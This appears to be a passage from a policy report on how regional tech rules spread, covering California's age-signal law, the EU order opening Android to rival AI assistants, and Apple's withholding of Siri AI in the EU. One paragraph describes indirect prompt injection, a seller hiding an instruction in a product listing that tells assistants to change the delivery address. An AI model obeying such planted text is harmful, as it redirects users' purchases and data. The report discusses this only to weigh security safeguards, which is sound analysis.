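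A volunteer project that sells nothing loses no profit by withholding its software from California (V is close to zero), although it may lose users and contributors. But it can't easily withhold it, because even if the project forbids Californians to use the software, other people can still give them copies.

Developers began looking for a shared solution in March 2026, when Aaron Rainbolt, who works on the privacy-focused distributions Kicksecure and Whonix, proposed a common interface that any distribution could implement. His message appears in full in a reply by Mahinovs (2026), *On the unfortunate need for an "age verification" API for legal compliance*. The interface had three functions, which set an age, set a date of birth, and returned an age bracket from 1 to 4. Each distribution would decide how to store the information, in a file that ordinary programs could not read. Kicksecure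 planned to store only the bracket.

Rainbolt considered requiring the user's permission before an app could read the bracket, but left this out because privacy-conscious users could simply lie. He was also unsure how the law applied to servers, virtual machines and computers with no graphical set-up. Older releases were another problem. Kicksecure and Whonix are built on Debian, whose maintainers might not want to add a Californian feature to a version that will be supported until 2033.

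Mahinovs, a Debian developer, suggested an optional package that administrators could install. It would store each user's date of birth, read a setting for the local jurisdiction and return the user's age bracket under that jurisdiction's rules. This would be a regional build in which the person installing the system chose the region. He was thinking partly of schools that run Debian, where thousands of pupils change brackets too often for staff to update the records by hand.

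### What the projects did

The most widespread change was to systemd, a collection of programs that starts and manages most Linux systems. Taylor proposed adding an optional date of birth to its user records, which already had fields for a name, email address and location. The project accepted the change on 18 March 2026 and the next day rejected a request to reverse it, according to Controlplane Labs' *An Optional Field*. Lennart Poettering, systemd's creator, said the field was "not a policy engine, not an API for apps", as Slashdot's *SystemD Adds Optional 'birthDate' Field* reports.

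The field is empty unless an administrator fills it in, and it accepts almost any date, including 1 January 1900. Taylor's plan also needed a question in each distribution's installer and a desktop program that would tell apps the age range but not the date. Without them, the field does nothing to meet the Act's requirements. The release notes for systemd 261, which Dubbs copied into *systemd-261.1*, give compatibility with other user databases as the reason for the field and don't mention California.

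In February 2026 MidnightBSD, a small desktop operating system descended from FreeBSD, changed its licence to bar Californians from using it on desktops from 1 January 2027, according to PC Gamer's *Resistance to operating system age checks* (2026). The magazine thought such a ban practically impossible to enforce. The licence later barred residents of any place that required age verification for operating systems. It's FOSS quotes a version of the licence that named Brazil and California, and would add Colorado, Illinois and New York if their bills passed.

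The project then added the feature after all in version 4.0.4, released on 31 March, which asks for an age whenever someone creates an account. According to MidnightBSD's *Releases*, the program that handles ages runs by default, and users in places without such a law may turn it off with one command. The system's package manager can also block apps for users below a set age, but no app had an age rating at release. Because the project could not tell where its users lived, it made a rule from a few jurisdictions the default for everyone and left users to work out whether the law applied to them.

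MidnightBSD's *Age Verification* distinguishes laws that only require asking for an age, such as California's, from laws that involve identity checks. The project responds to some of the identity-check laws with a ban. Its developers were unsure how Brazil's law applied to them. Taylor had grouped that law with California's, but Ageless Linux, a project that publishes instructions for removing age features, interprets it as forbidding self-declared ages.

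GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, refused to collect users' ages. On 20 March it promised that people anywhere could use it without giving personal information, and accepted that some regions might bar the sale of devices that run it, according to Privacy Guides' *GrapheneOS Won't Implement Age Verification* (2026). People in those regions could still download the software. Brazil's law had taken effect on 17 March, with fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9.5 million) per violation, as Tom's Hardware's *GrapheneOS refuses to comply with new age verification laws for operating systems* reports.

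Larger suppliers waited. In *Ubuntu's response to California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043)*, Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu distribution, said it had no concrete plans on how, or even whether, Ubuntu would change. A user on the company's forum objected to the idea and wanted no age feature "in any form". Soller (2026), principal engineer at the computer maker System76, advised developers in the mailing-list discussion not to build anything while the laws were ambiguous and likely to change. Meanwhile, System76's chief executive was talking to a Colorado senator, who suggested exempting open-source software from that state's bill.

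### The open-source exemption

Waiting turned out to be the easiest option. Colorado exempted open-source systems, partly because of System76's efforts, and its law does not start until 2028, according to Hall (2026) in *The Quiet Clause That May Save Linux From Age‑Verification Laws*. California followed with AB 1856, which amended the Act. Buffy Wicks, who had written AB 1043, introduced it after Linux developers and EFF raised concerns. The state Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 69 to 0 (CyberInsider, 2026), and the governor signed it on 10 September 2026.

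Colorado's exemption applies only if the provider places no technical or contractual limits on installing modified versions, while California's depends only on the licence. A company that sold a device with an open-source system and blocked modified versions might qualify in California but not in Colorado.

The scope of California's exemption is also unclear. EFF said in May that it was uncertain how the law would treat an open-source system inside a commercial product. SteamOS, the Linux-based system from the games company Valve, includes Valve's proprietary store and might still fall under the Act, according to Tom's Hardware's *California moves to exempt Linux from its upcoming age verification law* (2026). A project whose licence bars Californians might weaken its claim to the exemption, which requires a licence that lets recipients copy and modify the software.

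The exemption came almost six months after systemd accepted the date-of-birth field and MidnightBSD released its age prompt. By then, California's rule had changed software that people use around the world, although Taylor thinks someone would have proposed a similar field anyway. The rule had the most effect where the change was small and optional. Few projects were willing to ask every user for an age, and none of these projects adopted identity checks.

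Open-source licences also let users reverse such changes. By June 2026, a developer had released a version of systemd without the date-of-birth field, according to Linux Community's *Liberated systemd* (2026). Users could remove a permission prompt from an open-source AI agent in the same way.

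## The EU order opening Android to rival AI assistants

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give other companies' AI assistants the same access to Android phones that Google's own assistant, Gemini, has. Unlike the rules on charging ports, cookie banners and anti-theft locks, this order concerns AI. An assistant with the same access as Gemini can read the screen and operate the phone's apps, which makes it an AI agent.

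The order applies Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act, which requires a gatekeeper that controls an operating system to let other companies use, free of charge, the hardware and software features that its own services use. The duty binds Google for Android, Apple for the iPhone and iPad, and Microsoft for Windows, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary on the order. The commentary adds that a gatekeeper may take only strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of the system.

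Article 6(7) doesn't list the features a gatekeeper must open. The Commission can specify them in a specification decision, which sets out in binding terms how a gatekeeper must meet a duty in the Act. It has six months to do so and publishes draft measures for comment during that time, according to its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026). It opened proceedings on Google on 27 January 2026 and began consulting on a draft on 27 April.

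A specification decision carries no fine because it doesn't find that the gatekeeper broke the law (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). The Commission decides that in separate cases. A week after the order, it concluded two of them and fined Google €890 million over its search rankings and app store rules (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

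About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, named after Google's parent company. Other companies' assistants already run on those phones as ordinary apps. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who run Android's security and privacy work at Google, report in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity this way every day. But each app runs in its own sandbox, so ChatGPT can suggest a recipe but generally can't open another app and add the ingredients to a shopping list there, as Gemini can.

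### Eleven features in four groups

The order covers 11 Android features. Google may restrict five of them to assistants that have passed a certification process.

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant could do | Certification allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | Open over whatever is on the screen and use it as context | No |
| Invocation | Always-on wake word | Start when the user says a phrase, even with the display off | No |
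| Context | Central access to app data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and choose to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Make unprompted suggestions, such as showing a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Send a message or schedule a meeting through functions that apps offer | Yes |
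| Actions | Screen automation | Operate other apps the way a person would | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | System on-device models | Use the AI models already on the phone as well as Google's services can | No |
| Resources | Own on-device models | Install its own models and share them with other apps | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

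Wolters Kluwer counts 12 features, down from 13 in the April draft. The draft treated access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Calendar, as a separate feature, but the Commission now describes it as part of structured integration, which seems to explain the difference.

An assistant needs something from every group, because users have to be able to reach it, and it has to know what they are looking at, be able to act, and run fast enough to be useful. If Google kept one of these capabilities to itself, Gemini would still have an advantage that a rival couldn't overcome with better models.

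Google must open all 11 features on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own, and must do the engineering itself. It can't make access depend on the user choosing the assistant as the phone's default, or add steps that its own services don't need. When Google gives its own services a new function within one of these features, it must offer the function to rivals at the same time. Phone makers don't have to add hardware, so the wake word will work only on phones that have the necessary chip.

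### Ordering groceries in a second window

Screen automation gives an assistant the widest reach. The Commission's own example is a supermarket order. With a rival assistant that has permission to use the feature, it would go roughly like this:

1. The user asks the assistant to order everything on their shopping list from the local supermarket.
2. The assistant opens the shopping list app in a separate virtual window, which runs in the background, and reads the items.
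3. It opens the supermarket's app in the background too, searches for the first item and adds it to the basket, imitating a person's taps and typing.
4. It does the same for the other items and places the order, while the user reads messages on the ordinary screen.

Android can already do this for Gemini through a component called Computer Control, which Google reserves for its own services. Google must now let other assistants use Computer Control or something equally effective.

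Structured integration can achieve some of the same results, but only in apps whose developers have set it up. They use a part of Android called App Functions to publish actions such as "create a note", which the assistant calls directly. Screen automation should work with any app that a person can operate, including thousands whose makers never planned for AI.

It also exposes the assistant to whatever those apps display. A seller could hide an instruction in a product description telling assistants to change the delivery address, and a poorly protected assistant might obey it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and much of the dispute over the order is about who should check that an assistant can resist it.

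### Consent and certification

Users choose which assistants to install and which features each one may use. For app data and structured integration, the app must also agree to share. The Commission describes users consenting to an assistant's access to a feature, which is broader than approving a single action. In the grocery example, Android would control whether the assistant may use the virtual window. The assistant's own harness or the supermarket's app would probably determine whether the user sees another prompt before paying.

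For the five restricted features, Google may also set conditions that an assistant must meet. The conditions have to be objective and non-discriminatory, and Google may not add commercial ones. According to Wolters Kluwer, they can cover:

- The assistant's abilities: it must have reasoning advanced enough to interpret what a user wants and act on it autonomously.
- Its risks: it must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks".
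- Its developer: the company must keep up with newly found weaknesses in AI systems and have processes to monitor and assess how well its assistant withstands them.

The condition on abilities presumably stops a torch app from calling itself an assistant to get at the user's data. Services that don't use AI can ask for access through a separate process.

A developer can apply for certification to Google or to an independent authority. Google approves these authorities, appoints the body that hears appeals and can revoke certificates. It can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a consistent body of evidence that the assistant's conduct could cause severe and immediate harm to users. The text doesn't define how strong that evidence must be, and Wolters Kluwer's commentary warns that Google's existing tools for disabling harmful apps have a record of false alarms.

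The Commission set these deadlines:

- 1 February 2027: Google publishes draft certification terms for comment.
- 1 May 2027: Google publishes the final terms and starts taking applications. It or the authority must assess each one within four weeks.
- 1 August 2027: the features must be available, in Android 18.
- 1 August 2028: several assistants must be able to listen for their own wake words at the same time, in Android 19.

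A developer who applied on the first day would get an answer about two months before the features have to open. The April draft had set deadlines in early 2027, so Google gained roughly half a year.

### The security objections

On the day of the decision, Google objected in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*. It argued that assistants already have safe access to Android's capabilities because phone makers help vet them, and that the order gives outside apps powerful permissions without that check.

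Kleidermacher and Liderman gave more detailed objections in August. One is that Google can't restrict ambient data, the live stream from the microphone, camera and screen, to certified assistants. They fear that malware could get continuous, hidden access to it. The access shouldn't be hidden if developers follow the rules, since the Commission requires the same user consent and awareness as for Google's own services. But nobody has to check the developer first, and the order does look inconsistent here, because an assistant may need certification to dim the screen but not to listen through the microphone.

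They also object that users must be able to bypass certification and give any app a feature such as screen automation. The European Commission doesn't mention a bypass in its summary of the safeguards. If there is one, certification works more like a default setting, and a scammer on the phone could talk a victim through turning it off. Ashwini Rao, who signed the post and whose firm Eydle works on security, adds that users who must approve step after step tire of deciding and may stop paying attention.

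Twelve security specialists signed the post. Several work for laboratories that test and certify products, so they know the subject well but could gain business if certification played a larger role.

Apple and two think tanks had criticised the April draft, which had no certification scheme. Apple (2026) warned that assistants listening for a wake word could record people by accident, that access to data and apps could create risks, and that the measures could conflict with EU cybersecurity law. It suggested that the draft's only discernible goal was "open and unfettered access", according to MacRumors' *Apple Defends Google Against EU Proposal to Give AI Rivals Access* (2026). Apple has its own interest in the outcome, since Article 6(7) binds it too and it has chosen to keep its new Siri AI out of the EU. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a US think tank,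 argued that the measures would weaken the incentive to innovate on Android and treat Google like a public utility.

EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) proposed a compromise in which any assistant would get ordinary app-level access, while deep system access would require certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The final decision adds certification for the deeper features but lets Google write the criteria, whereas EPICENTER's proposal relied on a public standard.

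The Commission replies that the measures contain robust safeguards, and that the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act still apply to every assistant. Hirst (2026) reports in *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says* that Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, told reporters that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of their data. This is a strong assurance, given that the certification terms do not exist yet.

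Before the decision, Colville (2026) gave a fuller answer in *Google and Apple's Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy*. He works for Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. He accepts that a more open system gives attackers more opportunities, but points out that desktop computers, including Apple's own, have let outside programs extend the system for decades without a general breakdown in security. Spyware has got into closed app stores, and researchers have found vulnerabilities in Gemini too.

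The desktop comparison has limits, because AI agents have only recently been connected to desktops and phones hold people's banking apps and private messages. Colville's point about Gemini is harder to rebut. Google's assistant can also read a hidden instruction in a web page or an email, so the danger of prompt injection is a reason to test every agent, but it doesn't by itself justify reserving these features for Google. Nobody yet knows how much harm open access would cause, because the features haven't been opened.

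### The complaint that Google keeps control

Wolters Kluwer makes the opposite criticism, that the final decision gives back to Google some of the power the draft had taken away. The five restricted features matter most to a rival because they let it understand what the user is doing and act on it. A rival can't match Gemini on these features until it passes certification. Google writes the certification test for its competitors, and a condition such as being adequately hardened has no agreed measurement.

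The Commission had taken a stricter line with Apple. In March 2025 it specified how Apple must open the iPhone to other companies' connected devices, such as headphones and watches. It held that a gatekeeper can't decide which companies benefit from Article 6(7), or justify a restriction merely by claiming that other companies can't be trusted because they aren't the gatekeeper. The conditions for Android assistants include questions about the developer that come close to asking whether Google trusts it. According to the commentary, the most likely explanation is that the Commission thinks AI agents pose a different kind of risk than headphones do.

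The commentary also argues that outsiders will find it harder to check whether Google complies. The draft would have made Google supply public versions of all its progress reports. The final decision requires a public version of only the last report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others.

The wording of some duties also changed. For wake words, the draft required Google to create or open an API through which developers could register the sound of their own phrase. The final text requires only that developers be able to register it. A developer can test an API by calling it and comparing the result with the documentation. Checking whether developers can register a phrase takes the Commission more time and staff, because it has to test whether rivals get results as good as Gemini's.

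Accounts differ on how much control Google has over certification by independent authorities. Kleidermacher and Liderman complain that an app could get a certificate from one of these authorities without any oversight by Google, and want Google to keep the power to approve, suspend and revoke. In Wolters Kluwer's account of the measures, Google already approves the authorities and can suspend assistants and revoke certificates. Both accounts may be right if Google has no say in individual applications but approves the authorities that decide them and can revoke certificates later.

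### Google's appeal

On 29 September 2026, Google said it had appealed to the EU's General Court against the Android decision and a parallel one on sharing search data (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*). Google argues that the orders undermine privacy safeguards and create security risks for European users (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*).

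An appeal to the General Court doesn't suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders it. Google therefore has to keep preparing for the 2027 deadlines while the case runs. The court may not rule before then, since the dispute over the 2018 Android fine took eight years. If Google wins, it could close off the features again, but by then rivals may have built their assistants around them.

### What could spread beyond the EU

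According to TechSpot's *The EU is forcing Google to give rival AI assistants the same* (2026), the order covers Android phones in the EU. Neither Google's July statement nor the August post announces a plan to open the features elsewhere. The post includes a request for consultation so that Europeans aren't left with "weaker protections than the rest of the world". This suggests Google expects its current rules to continue in other regions, but a phrase from a campaign against the order is weak evidence of a product plan.

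The code for the APIs is likely to spread beyond the EU, because Google has good reason to build it into Android 18 once, for every phone. Gemini already uses most of these features, so much of the work is letting other apps call them and providing documentation and technical support. Google could then grant access only to assistants on phones in the EU, much as Apple turns on alternative app stores country by country. This country check would keep D, the cost of a separate regional version, low.

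G, the profit Google would lose by opening the features elsewhere, is probably high for wake words and screen automation, because they help persuade people to choose Gemini. That favours a regional build for those features. G is probably low for on-device models, which Google already lets outside developers use. Giving everyone equal performance on those models would cost Google little, and it might decide that separate rules for Europe aren't worth the effort.

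App developers could also make a later expansion easier. Once the maker of a messaging app has published its functions for European assistants, assistants in other countries can use the same functions if Google lets them in. Expansion could also come through phone makers, some of which already build in assistants from AI companies they have vetted.

The consent design is less likely to spread. Google can easily show a consent screen in one region only, and users have nothing to approve where rivals can't use the feature. But the ban on extra friction could change Gemini's own prompts. If Google wanted a prominent warning before a rival reads the screen, it might have to show the same warning for Gemini, at least in the EU. Google could also comply by giving rivals the same light prompts that Gemini has now, because the order requires equal treatment but sets no minimum for how clearly a prompt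 must explain what the user is agreeing to.

Certification could reach further, because it affects how companies build their assistants. If a developer trains its model to resist hidden instructions so that it passes certification, it would have little reason to keep a weaker model for users in Canada or India, since splitting the product at the training stage would save very little. Protections in the harness are easier to turn off by country, but a developer has no obvious reason to do so unless they slow the assistant down or block tasks that users want. How far these changes spread will depend on the terms, because a certificate that mostly requires policies and paperwork would change little in the product.

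Google might also want to use the scheme outside the EU, where the duty to give free access doesn't apply. It could charge certified assistants for access there, as Apple charges for contactless payments outside Europe, and G could then be small or even negative. Google's draft terms may give an early sign of its plans, since they could cover all assistants or only those that serve European users.

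Other governments could adopt a similar rule. Japan's smartphone law already covers voice assistants on the iPhone. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could impose comparable duties on Google, because its powers over large platforms extend to Android, according to the CMA's *SMS Decision Notice* (2025). EPICENTER presented its tiered plan partly as a more credible model for countries that follow the EU.

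Pressure from Washington discourages other governments from copying the order. After the July decision, ITIF (2026) warned that US policymakers would face growing calls to respond under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against countries whose policies burden American companies. A government that copied the order would open Android phones in its market to rival assistants, many of them American, but risk a trade dispute over Google.

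## Apple's decision to withhold Siri AI in the EU

Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act, the basis of the order to Google, also applies to Apple for the iPhone and iPad. On 8 June 2026 Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, and said it would not release the new version on those devices in the EU. Apple blamed the Act in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026). When iOS 27 came out on 14 September, EU iPhones kept the old Siri.

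### What Siri AI does, and on which devices

Siri AI can draw on a user's personal information and what is on the screen, and it can take actions in apps, according to the release notes in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27*. This makes it an AI agent, whereas the old Siri mostly answered questions and carried out fixed commands. It also includes an app for returning to past conversations, writing tools and a camera mode. It requires an iPhone 15 Pro or later.

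The Act covers only Apple's designated services, which are the App Store, the Safari browser, and the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad, according to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*. The Mac and Vision Pro operating systems are not designated, so Apple can offer Siri AI on those devices without opening anything to rivals.

| Device | Operating system designated under the Act | Siri AI in the EU |
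|---|---|---|
| iPhone and iPad | Yes | No |
| Mac | No | Yes |
| Vision Pro | No | Yes |
| Apple Watch | No | No, because it needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI |

Apple has also kept its smart-home display, HomeView, out of the EU, though it went on sale elsewhere in November 2026. Trend's *KI-Siri* (2026) attributes this to the same dispute.

### The Trusted System Agent

Apple's proposed way of meeting the access duty was the Trusted System Agent, a layer of software between rival assistants and the phone's data and apps. Apple has described it only in outline, so the details in this example are guesses. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to find a friend's flight number in their messages and put it in the calendar:

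1. ChatGPT sends its request to the layer, because it can't open the messages itself.
2. The layer finds the right message and passes on the flight number alone.
3. ChatGPT works out the calendar entry and asks the layer to create it.
4. The layer checks the action, perhaps asks the user to approve it, and makes the entry.

Under Apple's proposal, the rival's model could fulfil the request but would keep no data, according to trend.

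Under the later Android order, certified assistants will use the phone's features directly. Apple's layer could instead check each request, so a poorly protected assistant would do less damage. But Apple would decide what each competitor could see, and would have to show that competitors' assistants got results as good as Siri AI's.

Apple has not built the layer yet. Politis' *Apple-EU Clash Deepens Over New AI-Powered Siri*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says Apple proposed it in November 2025 and wanted regulators to approve it before development began. Apple planned to launch Siri AI in the EU and then introduce the layer gradually over 18 months. If the 18 months had started with the release of iOS 27, rivals would have waited until March 2028 for full access.

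### Two accounts of the refusal

Apple says the Commission rejected every solution the company proposed. It says regulators wanted any AI system to be able to read and send messages, make purchases and act in any app, without the user's "ongoing visibility and control". Apple points out that researchers have hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, accused the regulators of refusing to engage constructively.

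Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the Act prohibits new products, ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports. He said Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, and compared granting one to a police officer excusing a driver from the speed limit. An unnamed official told reporters the delay could have entrenched Siri AI for at least two years before others could compete, according to MacRumors (2026).

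Both sides agree that Apple wanted to launch first and open up later, but they disagree about whether the Trusted System Agent was a real plan. The European Commission says Apple developed no concrete proposal that would comply, and an official told the Financial Times that Apple had presented little beyond the basic concept. Apple may have considered the concept a solution, but the Commission did not see enough detail to assess it.

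Apple and the Commission also disagree about how much protection the Act allows. The Commission says rivals would need the user's consent for access, but Apple's objection is about what an assistant does after the user consents. Apple's description fits the Commission's April draft for Android, which had no certification scheme, better than the final July order, which added one. If the Commission would accept similar certification on the iPhone, the two sides are closer than they were in June.

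Apple could also complain that Google got more time. Google has until August 2027, more than a year after the order, to open Android's features, and it can keep offering Gemini meanwhile. The official quoted by MacRumors said the treatment differed because changes Google had made to Android prompted the Commission to open its formal consultation. The result still looks odd, because Google got a timetable after launching its assistant and Apple was refused even though it asked before launching. But launching first would have been risky for Apple, because the Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements.

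### The talks since June

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, held a video call on 30 June (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). An EU spokesperson called the exchange constructive. In October, the small print of Apple's HomeView announcement included a new line about working constructively with the EU to find a way forward (Schwuchow (2026), in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*).

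On 8 December John Ternus, who succeeded Cook in September, said in Berlin that Apple wanted to make Siri AI available to everyone, but in a way that preserved privacy and security. He gave no date, although the headline of trend's report was about an EU launch. Neither side has announced an agreement.

The reported launch dates come from journalists. According to *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026), Mark Gurman of Bloomberg estimated in early October that the delay would last about five months at best. That would mean a launch around March 2027. *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (mobiFlip, 2026) reports another journalist's impression from an Apple event that the mood was more optimistic than the small print suggested. It predicts a launch in spring 2027 with iOS 27.5, a guess based partly on Apple's past behaviour.

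### Earlier delays

Apple had held back iPhone features in the EU before, according to Cult of Mac. These included Apple Intelligence (its set of AI features) and iPhone Mirroring, which lets people operate their phone from a Mac.

| Feature | First release elsewhere | Release on iPhones in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone Mirroring | September 2024 | Still missing in September 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence | October 2024 | March 2025 |
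| Live Translation with AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Siri AI | September 2026 | Not by early December 2026 |

Apple also blamed the Act in June 2024, when it first said it would hold back Apple Intelligence in the EU. Apple Intelligence reached EU iPhones after a delay of about five months, and Live Translation after about three. The Act hadn't changed in between, so Apple either found a way to comply or decided the risk was acceptable.

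The delays to Apple Intelligence and Live Translation are imperfect guides to the delay for Siri AI. The first version of Apple Intelligence mostly rewrote and summarised text, and Live Translation needs little more than a microphone and earbuds. Opening them to rivals exposes much less of the phone than letting another company's assistant operate the phone's apps. iPhone Mirroring, which was delayed much longer, is a closer comparison because equal access could mean letting other companies' computers control an iPhone.

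### Why a firm would withhold a feature

Withholding Siri AI costs Apple the profit the assistant would have brought in the EU (V in the earlier cost comparison), which may be modest. As an invented example, if Apple sold 30 million iPhones a year in the EU at a profit of $300 each, and the missing assistant put off 2% of buyers, it would lose $180 million a year. If AI assistants became a main reason for choosing a phone and 10% of buyers left, it would lose $900 million a year. A firm might therefore withhold a feature for a year but find it too expensive to do so for five.

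Apple also loses HomeView sales, and developers in the EU can't test or use Siri AI features for their apps on iPhones there, even if most of their customers live elsewhere. On Apple's forum, one developer asked for a *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*, because simulator checks and unit tests don't seem to replace testing on a real phone. Ternus said in Berlin that European developers were adding Siri AI to their apps anyway because so many of their users are outside the EU. If he is right, Apple has not yet lost much developer support by withholding Siri AI.

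Withholding the feature gives Apple bargaining power. The Commission can fine Apple for launching a feature without opening it to rivals, but it accepts that only Apple can decide whether to launch. Customers who miss the feature may blame the Commission. Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, encouraged that view by calling the delay the "most serious negative outcome yet" of the Digital Markets Act, as Gadget Hacks' *Siri AI Delay in the EU* reports. The US government adds to the pressure. Asked about Siri, a White House official referred to a February 2025 memorandum on possible tariff retaliation against foreign fines, according to Politis.

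A rule that requires access for rivals gives a company more reason to withhold features than a rule on charging ports or choice screens does. To avoid the USB-C rule, Apple would have had to stop selling new iPhones in the EU. Article 6(7) requires it to share only the features that its own services use, so Apple can avoid giving rivals the access Siri AI would have had by withholding that one feature from EU iPhones.

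An access rule also raises the cost of complying, because Apple must build and maintain interfaces for its competitors. It probably lowers V, since an assistant brings in less profit when rival assistants can do the same things. Both changes make withholding more attractive, especially for a new feature that users don't yet depend on. Google would find it harder to withdraw Gemini capabilities that people in Europe already use.

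The Commission wants to keep Apple from using its control of the iPhone to win the market for AI assistants. Withholding Siri AI partly achieves this, because Siri AI can't gain a head start where Apple doesn't offer it. But EU iPhone users then have no assistant that can work across their apps, whether from Apple or a rival.

### Was Siri AI unfinished, or was Apple lobbying?

Apple says it can't yet comply with the EU's rules safely. Some journalists think Siri AI wasn't ready, and others think Apple is using the delay to get the rules changed.

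Some evidence suggests that Siri AI was unfinished. In February 2026 Apple ran into problems while testing its Siri upgrade, which it had planned to release in March, according to Bloomberg's *Apple’s Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026). The new version launched in English. German wasn't among the languages that Apple planned to add in October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. mobiFlip argues that Apple blamed the EU for a delay it needed anyway.

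Siri AI isn't available on iPhones in the EU, though it runs on Macs there. Apple had clearly not finished the software for opening the phone to rivals, which it had chosen not to start without approval. Missing languages can't explain why iPhone owners in Ireland don't have Siri AI, since it has worked in English elsewhere since September. Apple added more languages on 26 October, but people in France and Spain still can't use it on their phones.

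Gurman suspects that Apple is also holding Siri AI back so that unhappy customers put pressure on the Commission. The breadth of the delay fits this view, since Apple also withheld the conversation app, the writing tools and the camera mode, which seem to need less control over other apps than the rest of Siri AI does. mobiFlip suggests that Apple could have launched without some extras, as Google does with Gemini. But Apple may have built everything on one new system that is hard to divide, and it might also have left out anything doubtful for fear of a large fine.

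Japan, which has a similar law, is a partial comparison. Apple's June notice limited the delay to the EU, and Japanese was one of the languages planned for October. This suggests that the access terms the EU wants matter more to Apple than the existence of an access rule. It doesn't show whether Apple objects to those terms because they are unsafe or because they help its rivals.

How the dispute ends could reveal more. If Apple launches in spring 2027 with German added and no new layer for rivals, its safety argument would look weak, unless the Commission had relaxed its demands. If Apple launches after the Commission offers a gradual timetable, that would suggest that withholding Siri AI had worked as a bargaining tactic. Apple's account would be most credible if it built the Trusted System Agent, let outside researchers test it and launched Siri AI only once rivals could use the agent.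 Apple's internal records would be better evidence, particularly any that show whether engineers were working on access for rivals before June 2026.

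## What separates the rules that spread from those that did not

Of the seven rules examined so far, two led to a worldwide default, two changed products mainly in the region that made the rule, and one led Apple to keep a feature out of that region. The other two are still open. In the table, D is the cost of a separate version, as in the earlier cost comparison, and G is the profit lost elsewhere. Firms have published neither amount, so the entries are estimates based on the engineering and on how each firm makes money.

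| Rule | What it required | Cost of a separate version (D) | Profit lost by applying it elsewhere (G) | Did users want it? | Did other governments follow? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB-C port (EU) | A USB-C socket on phones and other devices | High for a new phone | Low | Probably, to share one cable between devices | Yes, including South Korea and Saudi Arabia | Worldwide |
| Consent banners (EU) | Consent before tracking | Low | High for sites that live on advertising | Unclear, because many people click out of habit | Yes, with similar privacy laws | Mostly regional |
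| Choice screens (EU) | A list of rival browsers or search engines | Very low | Probably high | Some did, but most kept their browser | Yes, Japan; India and the UK have taken steps | Regional |
| Anti-theft locks (Minnesota, California) | A way to disable a stolen phone | Low, but a regional lock deters fewer thieves | Probably negative | Yes | Hardly | Worldwide |
| Age signals (California) | An age question at set-up and an age bracket for apps | Low for large firms, high for open-source projects | Low for large firms | Some open-source users objected | Yes, Colorado | Undecided |
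| Android access (EU) | Equal access for rival AI assistants | Low | High for some features, low for others | Unknown until the features open | Not yet | Undecided |
| iPhone access (EU) | Equal access to the features Siri AI uses | Low | Probably high | Unknown | Japan has a similar law | Withheld |

### Bradford's conditions

Market size can't explain the different outcomes. Five of the rules came from the EU and applied to much the same consumers, yet they led to a worldwide port, a regional browser screen and a missing assistant. Minnesota and California have far fewer consumers than the EU, but the locks their laws required became a default everywhere. A large market does help explain why firms comply at all, since Apple kept selling iPhones in the EU under all five rules.

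Regulatory capacity doesn't explain the differences either, since the EU could penalise firms for breaking any of its rules. Strong enforcement can even hinder a rule's spread. The threat of a large fine gave Apple a reason to keep Siri AI off EU iPhones until it was sure of complying.

Strictness also does little to explain which rules spread, because each rule demanded something that most other governments did not. Within a rule, the most demanding part often spread least. For example, many websites show Americans a consent banner but start tracking them before they click.

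The charging rule met Bradford's condition of inelastic targets in the usual sense, because phone owners don't leave Europe to escape it. But Siri AI is a more elastic target than the iPhone, because Apple can keep it out of Europe even though its customers stay there.

Non-divisibility explains more than the other four conditions. It fits the charging port, which was expensive to vary by region, and the banners and choice screens, which were easy to vary. It doesn't fit the anti-theft locks, because Apple and Google could have used a country switch and chose not to. Bradford allows for firms that prefer uniformity, but the locks are still an exception to the condition.

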